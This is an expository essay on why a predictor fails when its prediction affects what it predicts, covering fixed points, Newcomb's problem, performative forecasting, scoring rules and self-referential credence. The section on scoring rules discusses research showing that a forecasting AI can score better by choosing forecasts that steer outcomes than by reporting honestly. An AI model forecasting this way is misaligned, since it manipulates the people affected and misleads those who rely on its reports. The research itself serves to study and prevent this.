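Embedded predictors are often right. An astronomer's computer exerts a slight pull on Jupiter, but we can ignore it when predicting where Jupiter will be. Prediction is harder when Bob's action *A* depends on Alice's prediction *P*, so that *A* = *f*(*P*) for some reaction *f*. To be right, Alice then needs a fixed point, *P* = *f*(*P*). Alvin Goldman imagined a "book of life" that correctly tells the whole story of a person who reads it. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book could exist in some universe, but they regard this as a quirky exception in which every one of the reader's reactions leaves the book true.

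### Why does Alice fail?

Ismael denies that anyone inside a deterministic world could have all the information we have given Alice. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, is enough by itself to determine what happens next, because an object missing from the list could exert a force. Alice would also have to know that her list was complete, and Ismael argues that she could not learn this from any amount of observation.

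In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some events can affect the box by noon even though no signal from them can reach Alice by 11:59. Light from the Sun takes about 8 minutes and 20 seconds to reach the Earth. A solar flare at 11:51 could disturb the box at 11:59:20, but Alice could have seen no sign of it when she wrote down her prediction.

These limits are real, but they don't seem to explain why Alice fails. A bystander can't know the complete state of the world either, yet he easily predicts the light once he sees which prediction goes in. Another problem, which Dorst raises in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, is that Alice doesn't have to know the complete state, because the paradox arises even if she only guesses it correctly. She might gather every fact about some past moment, stop looking for more, and guess that she has them all. Dorst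 also describes a small world, a grid of cells in which simple rules fix each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. If the edges of the grid were clearly labelled, someone inside could explore all of it.

Ismael's second explanation works better. Every causal route from the past to the light passes through Alice's prediction. To predict the light, she must first predict what she will predict, and whenever she takes that into account, she has to change her prediction. This would happen even with complete information.

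Dorst defends a different solution, which Ismael proposed in an earlier book and later gave up. It relies on Humeanism, the view that the laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens rather than making it happen. Suppose Alice uses what she takes to be the laws to predict green, and the box shows red. The red light is part of the history that the laws summarise, so she was wrong about the laws. Dorst compares her to someone who must guess which melody a pianist is playing by striking a note on the same piano. The note becomes part of the melody, so the correspondence between notes and melodies can be rigged to make every guess wrong.

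Dorst argues that if the laws already exist and govern what happens, it is very strange that Alice can't guess them. His example is Avi, a scholar who has guessed the laws and the complete state of the world at some past time. Her envious colleague Trey plans to build a contrary box, use her guess to calculate which light it will show, and feed the result into the box. If he does this correctly, her guess must be wrong, however she revises it. She therefore has a reason to talk him out of it.

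This solution has a serious drawback. The summary must still be unsettled when Alice makes her prediction, so Dorst has to add a view of time on which the future does not exist yet. He concedes that one such view, on which only the present exists, seems incompatible with some of our best physics.

A simpler explanation of Avi's case is also available, which is that she may be right about the laws and the state, and the mistake may be in Trey's calculation. Trey and his computer are part of the world she made her guess about, so calculating from a correct guess requires Trey to work out what he himself will feed into the box. Dorst grants that it is obvious why nobody can guess the light correctly and then feed that guess in. Trey also feeds the light he calculates into the box, so his answer can't be correct either.

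Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect predictor is possible. Suppose someone claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast, and adds that you will choose not to have them because you heard the prediction. The claim is incoherent, and we can see why without appealing to determinism or a superhuman intellect. Dorst takes them to hold that a logical impossibility of this kind needs no explanation, and replies that we should still prefer to have one. For example, if we ask why an unstoppable force can't meet an immovable object, we learn that there are no unstoppable forces, because no force is the largest possible.

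Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, gives an explanation that takes no view about laws or time. Five dominoes stand in a row, and the first is about to fall. Alice has a heavy block and two slots to put it in. In the near slot it props up the last domino, and in the far slot it lets the domino fall. She must predict whether the last domino will fall by putting the block in the near slot for "it will fall" or the far slot for "it will stand".

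Stated without reference to prediction, Alice's task is either to put the block in the near slot and have the domino fall, or to put it in the far slot and have the domino stand. Both are physically impossible. Alice already knows everything relevant, and a faster computer would not help, because it would not change how the domino behaves.

This seems to be the most convincing explanation when Alice has to give Bob her prediction. It explains less when Bob never receives the prediction and has to work it out himself.

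### When Alice is her own reader

The computer scientist David Wolpert showed that Alice faces a limit even without Bob. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* explains his starting point, which is that predicting, measuring and remembering share a structure. In each, someone sets up a device and specifies a question, and the device gives an answer. Wolpert calls anything that does this an inference device, and a person can be one.

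*Physical limits of inference*, his 2007 paper, proves that for every device there is some two-valued quantity it can't infer. One such quantity is the opposite of the device's own answer. Asking Alice for it means asking whether her answer will be "no", and we have already seen that either answer would be false.

Alice is now both the predictor and the contrary reader. Her prediction and the event it is about are the same event, so the argument doesn't depend on any facts about Bob or his wiring. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics and holds however much computing power Alice has. With the box with two lights, she could wait until noon and look, but waiting doesn't help here because there is nothing to see until she answers.

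A second device may be able to infer what the first one can't. However, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every way of setting up one is compatible with every way of setting up the other.

To see why, suppose Alice and Bob are distinguishable devices that can infer each other. We set up Alice to answer "Will Bob say yes?" and Bob to answer "Will Alice say no?" If Alice is right, she gives the same answer as Bob, and if Bob is right, he gives the opposite answer to Alice, so they can't both be right.

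Wolpert's theorem applies broadly, but the question Alice can't answer correctly is a strange one, because its answer depends on what she says. The theorem doesn't rule out her correctly answering every question that lacks this dependence. Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that such a limit had always seemed pretty obvious to him and that he doubted Laplace would have disagreed, though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions.

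Takács makes the stronger claim that even a fully deterministic agent can't predict its own future states. This can't be true of every prediction. If Alice writes "The next word I write will be *done*" and then writes "done", she has predicted herself correctly. She gets into difficulty if she tries to calculate a decision in advance while remaining ready to act against the result.

Ismael discusses a related argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd that an agent can't in general find out what it will decide without doing at least as much work as making the decision. Ismael replies that even if Alice had a quick method, she could look at its result and do the opposite, so the amount of work isn't what matters. Her reply seems right for someone who wants to defy predictions of her own choices, but Lloyd's argument also applies to someone who would happily go along with the prediction and wants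 it early.

### A reader who recomputes the prediction

Scriven argues by contradiction that Alice can't predict what Bob will do if he recomputes her prediction. If her information correctly implied that Bob would show red, Bob would work this out and show green, making the implication false. Her information must therefore imply either a false prediction or no prediction.

Rummens and Cuypers object that this confuses what the information implies with what Alice can derive from it. In a deterministic world, complete information about the past implies which light Bob will show, and an external predictor could derive it. But Alice's derivation is a physical event that affects what Bob does. Their correction seems right, but Scriven still has the conclusion he most needs, that Alice can't make the prediction.

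The philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a more serious gap in Scriven's argument, which requires both Alice and Bob to be able to finish their calculations. If Alice can't finish, her failure shows only that she needed a better computer. If Bob can't, he has nothing to defy. But the amount of calculation Alice needs depends on how much Bob does, because she has to predict the result of his calculation, and the amount Bob needs depends on how much she does. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) argue that we have no reason to think any pair of amounts would be enough for both.

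If Alice can do enough calculation to finish and Bob can't, she predicts him correctly. If only Bob can, she has to guess. The claim that both could in principle do enough is ambiguous. For any given Bob, some Alice could do enough, and for any given Alice, some Bob could, but it doesn't follow that an Alice and a Bob could both do enough against each other.

Lewis and Richardson therefore accept that each predictor has some reader it cannot predict, but they deny that Scriven has shown that there is some reader no predictor can predict. The first claim does not imply the second, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. Scriven's comparison of his result with Gödel's theorem supports only the first claim, because no single statement is unprovable in every system.

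Scriven could try to strengthen his argument by giving Bob unlimited time, so that Bob postpones his choice until he has either copied Alice's prediction or found that she can't finish. Lewis and Richardson reply that if Bob can have unlimited time, so can Alice. If either of them finished, the other could eventually finish too, and both would then have done enough calculation, Alice to predict Bob and Bob to copy her prediction. So unless Scriven's hidden assumption is true, neither ever finishes. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. But in the halting proof, where nobody has a deadline, Alice and Bob can wait forever.

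Rummens and Cuypers answer that a deadline removes the problem. They imagine Alice and Bob changing their minds in response to each other, and consider three cases:

| Alice's speed | Bob's speed | Result without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | It depends on who is faster, and for any Alice we can choose a faster Bob. |
| Infinite | Infinite | They go back and forth endlessly, because *P* = not-*P* has no solution. |
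| Infinite | Finite | Alice wins by waiting until Bob has no time left to react. |

In the last case, Alice hardly makes a prediction. If she must commit to a prediction at 11:59 and Bob acts at noon, he has a minute to respond to it, so she fails however fast she is.

Their answer works when Bob receives the prediction, because he needs only a moment to do the opposite. A simple box with two lights therefore defeats every predictor who has to give it the prediction before it acts. If Bob has to recompute the prediction himself, a minute may be far too short, and he can defeat only those predictors whose calculations he has time to repeat.

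The number of options Bob has also limits how many predictors he can be sure of proving wrong. Scriven points out that this limit is one fewer than the number of options. If Bob can choose only red or green, and one person predicts red and another predicts green, one of them will be right even if Bob wants to prove them both wrong.

### Counting the steps

Suppose Alice is a program that must predict within 1,000,000 steps which light Bob will show. Bob contains a copy of her. He takes 200 steps to write out his own text, up to 1,000,000 to run the copy on it, and 1 more to choose the light the copy didn't predict. He finishes within 1,000,201 steps, and Alice's prediction is wrong.

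The obvious way to predict Bob is to run him and watch what he does, but the predictor would run out of time because running Bob includes running a copy of her. A cleverer method wouldn't help, because the copy would use it too.

If we give a new Alice 10,000,000 steps, she can predict the old Bob. Even if she needs five steps to imitate each of his, that takes only 5,001,005 steps. A new Bob who contains the new Alice can still defeat her, but he needs up to 10,000,201 steps. If he must stop after 1,000,201 steps and then show red, she can imitate him until he stops and correctly answer "red".

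| Alice's limit | Limit of the Bob built from her | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 steps | 1,000,201 steps | Bob finishes running the copy, and Alice is wrong. |
| 10,000,000 steps | 1,000,201 steps | Bob runs out of time, and Alice is right. |
| 10,000,000 steps | 10,000,201 steps | Bob finishes running the copy, and Alice is wrong. |

As Lewis and Richardson suspected, no row has both enough time for Alice to imitate Bob to the end and enough time for Bob to repeat her calculation.

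In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, a general result of this kind. They showed that with sufficiently more time, computers can solve yes-or-no problems that they can't solve with less. For inputs of length *n*, for example, a program can solve some problems in about *n*³ steps that no program can solve in about *n*² steps. In the general proof, a single Bob has to imitate every possible fast Alice, instead of containing a copy of just one. That takes extra work, so he needs an advantage of more than 201 steps.

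The step count also bears on Victor Gijsbers's claim that the paradox is related to the halting problem. Syrakos objects that we can always find out what a program does in its first trillion steps. He says that only questions about an unlimited future can be undecidable, while the paradox concerns a known time such as noon. He is right that some program can answer every question in the table. But the diagonal argument also works with a deadline, where it shows that a particular Alice can't find the answer in time.

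Rummens also disagrees with Gijsbers, because the Alice who writes 0 by default can work out exactly what will happen and still can't write the right answer. His example seems to show that if Bob receives the prediction, he can make Alice fail even without the halting problem or a shortage of time.

### What secrecy changes

Alice can also protect a prediction by keeping it from Bob. This matters in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is open and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Bob can take both boxes or only box B. Alice, who is very good at predicting such choices, has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that he would take only that box. If she predicted that he would take both, she left it empty.

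Philosophers mostly argue about what Bob should do. He gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever is in box B. But suppose Alice is right with probability *p*, whichever choice people make. People who take only box B get *p* × $1,000,000 on average, while people who take both get $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. The first amount is larger whenever *p* is above 0.5005.

The lid interests us more because it hides Alice's prediction from Bob. He may badly want to prove her wrong, but he can't see which prediction to defy. He will take either one box or two, and nothing prevents Alice from predicting his choice correctly.

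Now make box B out of glass. Bob sees whether it is full before he chooses, so its contents tell him what Alice predicted.

| Bob's rule | If he sees $1,000,000 | If he sees nothing | What Alice can correctly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | takes both | takes only box B | neither |
| Compliant | takes only box B | takes both | fill it or leave it empty |
| Always takes one box | takes only box B | takes only box B | fill it |
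| Always takes two boxes | takes both | takes both | leave it empty |

If Bob is contrary, Alice is wrong whatever she predicts. He leaves with $1,001,000 if she fills the box, and with nothing if she doesn't. Studying his character further won't help her, because she may already know his exact rule.

She can succeed if she instead predicts what Bob would do on seeing box B full, and fills it only if she predicts that he would take it alone. The contrary Bob would take both boxes if he saw B full, so she leaves it empty, and he then takes only the empty box. Her prediction is still correct, because it was about what he would do if B were full. She has predicted his rule, as a bystander can, without having to predict which boxes he actually takes.

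If Bob can recompute the predictor's prediction, he can work out what is in the box even with the lid closed. To prevent this, she can try to calculate for longer than he can, or she can keep some of her information secret.

Scriven describes how Alice could predict even a contrary Bob by keeping secret some of what she knows. Suppose Bob thinks Alice knows only that he has shown red every day this week. He expects her to predict red, so he decides to show green. But Alice also knows that he is contrary, and she knows what he thinks she knows, so she predicts green. She is right as long as he stays mistaken about her information.

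She may find it hard to profit from her secret more than once, because acting on it can give it away, as the insurance agent's refusal did. Scriven advises saving such information until the gain from using it is very large.

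## When a probability forecast can survive being read

A contrary Bob can defeat "he will act" and "he will not act", but Alice has another option, which is to announce a probability. Suppose she publishes *p*, a number between 0 and 1, as the chance that Bob will act. Bob reads it, and his chance of acting becomes *f*(*p*). Her forecast is correct if

*f*(*p*) = *p*,

so a correct forecast is a fixed point. One outcome can't show whether she found it, because a forecast of 30% is compatible with Bob acting and with his not acting. (Comparing forecasts with outcomes over many cases is a separate problem, which comes up when Alice forecasts Bob repeatedly.)

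### Gradual and abrupt readers

A correct forecast always exists if *f* is continuous, which means that his chance never jumps as the forecast changes. The gap *f*(*p*) − *p* is then continuous too. It equals *f*(0) at *p* = 0, which can't be negative, and *f*(1) − 1 at *p* = 1, which can't be positive. By the intermediate value theorem, the gap must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and at that point *f*(*p*) = *p*.

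The proof works even if Bob is strongly contrary. Suppose *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, so that a forecast of 90% gives him a 10% chance of acting. If Alice publishes 50%, his chance of acting is 50%, so her forecast is correct.

Now suppose Bob acts if Alice's forecast *p* is below one half and otherwise doesn't. If Alice publishes 0.49, he is certain to act, and if she publishes 0.5, he is certain not to. The gap between his probability of acting and her forecast jumps from 0.51 to −0.5 without passing through zero, so no forecast is correct.

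We can remove the jump by making Bob slightly less precise, so that his chance of acting falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Then 0.5 is correct again, but when Bob reads 0.5, something random has to decide what he does. If the number he reads fully determines his action, *f* can only take the values 0 and 1, and a continuous function with only those values is constant. So if Bob reacts to forecasts without any randomness, *f* always has a jump somewhere, and the theorem doesn't help Alice predict him.

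### Elections and markets

The same reasoning applies to a published share of the vote. Suppose some voters desert a candidate when her lead looks safe, so that if a pollster publishes a share *p*, she gets 0.7 − 0.4*p*. If he publishes 70%, she gets 42%. If he publishes 42%, she gets 53.2%. The forecast comes true only if *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which means he must publish 50%.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces social scientists' worry about forecasts of this kind back to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 work on economic forecasting. Robert Merton's 1948 work on self-fulfilling prophecies set off a larger debate about whether anyone could make a correct public prediction about society. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that it was possible, and Herbert Simon argued the same for election polls.

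*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out Grunberg and Modigliani's argument. They consider the price of a commodity whose suppliers read a published price forecast *P*. The resulting price is *R*(*P*), and if *R* is continuous and bounded, some forecast satisfies *P* = *R*(*P*). Both papers use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result we have just proved to forecasts of several numbers. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction would remain even if the forecaster kept his forecast private.

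That conclusion seems too optimistic, because a correct forecast can exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the whole of *R*, including how far people will believe him. Suppose the voters in our example trust the poll less than the pollster thinks, and the true share is 0.7 − 0.2*p*. If the pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 60%, whereas a forecast of about 58.3% would have been correct.

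In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a more detailed economy, with markets under uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model drops the assumption that the forecaster knows how far people will believe him. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Everyone revises their expectations after an error. If a significant share of the population are hermits, behaviour settles at a level that doesn't depend on the forecast, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker, what happens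 depends on what they expect. A public forecast can then be correct even where no correct private one was possible, provided they fully believe the forecaster.

A contrary crowd causes less trouble here than a compliant one because the hermits want to do the opposite of each other rather than defy the forecaster. For example, a driver who takes the back road because he expects a jam has no interest in proving the traffic report wrong.

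### Can votes be continuous?

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was wrong to treat votes as continuous. He added that mathematics alone can't establish facts about society, even about what is possible, and that the proof was redundant because experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true. Simon replied in the journal *Inquiry* the same year. The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the first objection in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

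Aubert is correct that the theorem can fail when votes are counted in whole numbers, but the resulting error can be small. Suppose there are 101 voters, and a forecast of *k* votes produces 70.7 − 0.4*k*, rounded to the nearest whole vote. A forecast of 50 produces 51 votes, and a forecast of 51 produces 50. No forecast is exactly right, but these two miss by only one vote.

In general, suppose that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than *m* votes. The gap between result and forecast then changes by at most *m* + 1 at each step. The gap starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero, so for some forecast the two differ by at most (*m* + 1)/2 votes. If *m* is small, the pollster can be nearly right.

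The objection is much more serious if many people react to a single threshold. Suppose a candidate gets 60% of the vote when the published forecast puts her below half, and 40% otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 10 percentage points. The pollster can't correctly name the winner either, because she wins if he predicts that she will lose and loses if he predicts that she will win. Simon's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that reactions are continuous. Whether real voters' reactions are continuous is an empirical question, and Aubert's second objection is sound on that point.

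*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes a related criticism, arguing that the real burden of Simon's proof is not mathematical and that we should stop treating people's reactions to social knowledge as a minor irregularity.

A more recent paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, claims that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. This is compatible with the Bob who acts only when the forecast is below one half. He falsifies any single number we give him, but the paper's standard of accuracy applies across many predictions.

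### More than one correct forecast

If Bob is compliant, there may be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

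*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last part is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these is a correct forecast. The bank will probably survive if the newspaper publishes 10% and will probably fail if it publishes 90%. The newspaper can defend either forecast as accurate, though each is accurate partly because the newspaper published it.

As with the compliant Bob and his two lights, more information won't settle which forecast to publish. Someone has to choose on other grounds, such as how each forecast would affect the depositors.

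There is only one correct forecast if moving the forecast by any amount moves Bob's chance by at most some fixed fraction of that amount, where the fraction is less than one, say 40%. Two correct forecasts 10 points apart would have to produce chances 10 points apart, but the chances could differ by at most 4. The election example meets this condition, but the bank example doesn't, because near 60% the chance of a run changes faster than the forecast does.

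### What a score rewards

So far we have assumed that Alice wants to publish a correct forecast. In practice, her pay may depend on how accurate the forecast turns out to be, usually as measured by a scoring rule. Under the Brier score, for example, her penalty is (1 − *p*)² if Bob acts and *p*² if he doesn't. When her forecast has no effect on Bob, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting exactly what she believes. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

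Oesterheld and colleagues show that these rules generally stop rewarding honesty once the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose encouragement helps Bob, and his chance of finishing a race is 0.36 + 0.4*p*. The only correct forecast is 60%. Alice's expected charge is

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The first part measures how wrong her forecast is. The second measures how uncertain the result is, and it gets smaller as Bob's chance moves away from one half.

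| Alice's forecast | Bob's chance | Charge for error | Charge for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.0036 | 0.2464 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.24 |

Alice gets her best expected score by announcing 80%, although she knows that Bob's chance will be 68%. The error lowers her score a little, but her announcement also makes the race more predictable, which raises it by more. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an Alignment Forum post, suggests that the same incentive explains why people are overconfident in tasks where confidence helps. To accept this, we would need evidence that something like a score shapes their confidence.

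The example is typical. If Alice's best forecast under the Brier score lies strictly between 0 and 1, calculus gives

*p* − *f*(*p*) = (slope of *f* at *p*) × (*p* − 0.5).

In the race, this is 0.8 − 0.68 = 0.4 × 0.3. Both sides are zero only if the forecast is exactly one half or Bob's reaction is flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for every sufficiently smooth strictly proper rule. If we draw Bob's reaction at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, the probability that a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 is also correct is zero.

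In the bank example, a newspaper that cared only about its Brier score would announce that a run was certain. A forecast of 100% produces a run with probability 94.6% and has the lowest expected penalty, 0.054. Either of the correct forecasts, 10% or 90%, has an expected penalty of 0.09.

A better scoring rule can fix this when there are two outcomes and we know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects Bob. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which every best-scoring forecast is as close to correct as we like. They also prove that under every rule with this guarantee, the stakes differ enormously from one probability to another. A rule might have to offer a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. Even under these rules, if several forecasts are correct, the forecaster has a reason to prefer the highest or the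 lowest of them.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can give the same guarantee, so some error remains possible. When the forecaster has little influence, the tightest limit we can guarantee on that error shrinks only in proportion to the influence. The paper's simulations suggest that errors of 5 to 10 percentage points or more are common, though the simulated reactions are very simple.

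Oesterheld and colleagues are interested in AI systems built only to answer questions, which might be safer than systems that pursue goals of their own. A system that chooses forecasts for their effect on its score is already pursuing something other than accuracy. They therefore also consider a method in which Alice treats Bob's current chance as fixed, reports it, waits for him to react, and repeats the process with his new chance. She never chooses a forecast for its effect on him. If this process converges, it reaches a correct forecast, and which one it reaches depends on her first forecast.

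### Forecasting again after each reaction

Companies do something like this when they retrain a statistical model. Suppose a lender's model rates some borrowers as risky, the lender charges them higher interest, and the higher payments cause more of them to default. The lender then fits a new model to the new data, which changes the interest rates again. Perdomo and colleagues studied such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model stable if it is still the best fit to the data that appear after people react to it. They call it optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that appear after people react to it. The stable and optimal models can differ, as the honest and best-scoring forecasts did in the race.

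In the election, whether retraining works depends on how voters react to the forecast. A pollster who begins with 70% and then publishes each result as his next forecast will publish 42%, 53.2%, 48.7% and 50.5%. Each error is 40% as large as the previous one and in the opposite direction, so he soon gets very close to 50%. But if the true share were 1 − *p*, a pollster who began with 30% would alternate between 30% and 70% forever and never reach the correct forecast, which is still 50%. He could publish 50% at once if he knew how voters react.

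The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the general condition. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the model's loss curves around its best setting, and β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of that loss. The more sharply the loss curves, the less the best setting moves when the data shift, so each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. When the forecast is a single number and we measure loss by squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition is ε < 1. In the election ε is 0.4, so the forecasts converge. When the share is 1 − *p*, ε is 1, and retraining alternates between *p* and 1 − *p*.

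Retraining can still settle when the condition fails. If the bank's newspaper begins with a forecast of 50%, it moves to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually approaches 10%. If it begins with 70%, it moves to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and approaches 90%. It settles at 60% only if it starts there, because any small error grows. The newspaper's first forecast therefore largely determines whether the bank is more likely to survive or fail, even though the newspaper has no preference between the two.

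*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier work on convergence relied on a limit like ε, under which a small change in predictions causes only a small change in the data. There is no such limit if Bob acts only when Alice's forecast is below one half. If she keeps publishing his latest chance of acting as her new forecast, it alternates between 0 and 1.

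*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to several models that retrain at once and affect each other's data, and recovers the same condition when there is only one model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* applies it to language models that learn partly from text generated by earlier models. Other researchers had found that such training can make a model lose some of the variety in its original data, a problem known as model collapse.

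### When Bob reads a credence

A person's credence can also affect the event it is about, even if she never publishes it. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She is no good at pretending, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below one half.

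The boss is like the Bob who acts only when the forecast is below one half, except that the boss reads what Alice believes. He promotes her if her credence that she will be promoted is 0.3, but not if it is 0.8.

In 2013 Michael Caie used cases like this to challenge the basic rule that a person's credences should be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Those laws require, among other things, that credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1. James Joyce's popular argument for coherence appeals to accuracy. Alice's inaccuracy can be measured by adding up the squared distances between her credences and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.

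Suppose Alice has credence 0.5 that she will get the promotion and credence 1 that she won't. These add up to 1.5. The argument tells her to compare them with 0.25 and 0.75:

| Credences | Inaccuracy if she gets it | Inaccuracy if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

Credences of 0.25 that Alice will get the promotion and 0.75 that she won't are coherent, and they are less inaccurate than 0.5 and 1 whether or not she gets it. But changing her credences also changes whether she gets it. With 0.5 and 1, she doesn't get the promotion, and her inaccuracy is 0.25. With 0.25 and 0.75, she would get it, and her inaccuracy would be 1.125. Her best coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, with an inaccuracy of 0.5. Caie concluded that incoherent credences can be rational, because Alice should care only about how accurate her credences would be if she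 had them.

Campbell-Moore replies that this way of judging credences has much worse consequences than the loss of coherence in one odd case. It can require a person to have negative credences, to be wrong about her own credences, and to give different credences to two logically equivalent statements. The credences it recommends also depend on how we measure inaccuracy. She proposes instead that Alice use her current credences to estimate how accurate other credences would be, without counting how adopting them would change the world.

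Alice can't be coherent, know her boss's rule, and be certain of her own credence that she'll be promoted all at once. If that credence is 0.5 or more, she can infer that she won't get the promotion, so it should be 0. If it is less than 0.5, she can infer that she will, so it should be 1. The obvious thing to give up is perfect knowledge of her own credences. According to PhilPeople's summary of Campbell-Moore's 2015 reply to Caie, coherence isn't to blame for this failure of self-knowledge.

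A bookmaker who knows Alice's boss can also take money from her if she will buy or sell one-dollar tickets on the promotion at the price her credence sets. If her credence is 0.5 or more, he can sell her a ticket that will pay nothing. If it is less than 0.5, he can buy one from her for under 50 cents and collect a dollar. Campbell-Moore advises her not to bet with her credences in such a case.

Carr argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that the dispute leaves us with an awkward choice. Suppose a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. Every credence is then a fixed point, but the expected Brier penalty at credence *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest at 0 and 1. If accuracy is the aim and you count the effects of your beliefs, you should become certain of success or certain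 of failure, even though the teacher has given you no evidence for either. Greaves accepts this conclusion. Carr rejects it, preferring to keep coherence and the usual rules for learning from evidence. But then we can no longer justify those rules by saying that belief aims at the truth, at least until someone explains what belief aims at instead. Campbell-Moore's proposal seems to need the same explanation, since it also sets aside what would happen if Alice adopted the credences she is considering.

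Both sides have assumed that Alice must have some exact credence. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability. A Kripkean Proposal* (Campbell-Moore 2015) develops a theory in which some statements about their own probability get only a range of values. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) argues that a rational person should suspend judgement about them. If Alice does that, she doesn't have a credence of one half or more, so she gets the promotion. Her colleagues can confidently predict this, but if she became confident of it too, she would lose the promotion.

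## Forecasting a reader again and again

A hundred days' outcomes can refute a forecast of 50%, although a single day's outcome can't. Suppose Bob shows a red or green light every day at noon, and Alice predicts each day's color after seeing all the earlier ones. She can now learn from her mistakes, and we can ask how well she does in the long run.

Let's start with plain predictions of one light or the other. Suppose Alice always names the light Bob has shown more often so far, and names red when they are level. A contrary Bob then produces this record:

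| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice predicts | red | green | red | green | red | green |
| Bob shows | green | red | green | red | green | red |

Alice is wrong every day, even though Bob's lights alternate and anyone else would notice the pattern within a week. We could teach her to look for alternation, but Bob uses her method to choose his lights, so his pattern would change too.

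### Patterns built from the predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define exactly how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. He argued, in a paper reprinted as *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1979), that no such definition can match what a reasonably good human judge might achieve without one.

Sterkenburg (2017), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a simple version of the proof. Suppose Alice gives a probability for each light. She must be a program, and she must eventually learn every pattern that a program can produce, meaning that from some day on she always gives the next light a probability above one half. Each day, Bob computes her probability for red. If it is above one half he shows green, and otherwise he shows red, so she never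 gives more than one half to the light he shows. Because Alice is a program, Bob can be one too, so his lights form a pattern that a program can produce but that she never learns.

Carnap objected to the patterns Putnam had in mind, such as a law that puts red at the prime-numbered places in a sequence, which he said "no physicist would seriously consider". He wanted to allow only laws in which the next result depends on a fixed number of results just before it. This restriction may be fair for predicting nature, but it doesn't protect Alice from an opponent. Bob's alternating lights defeated her while obeying a law of the kind Carnap allowed.

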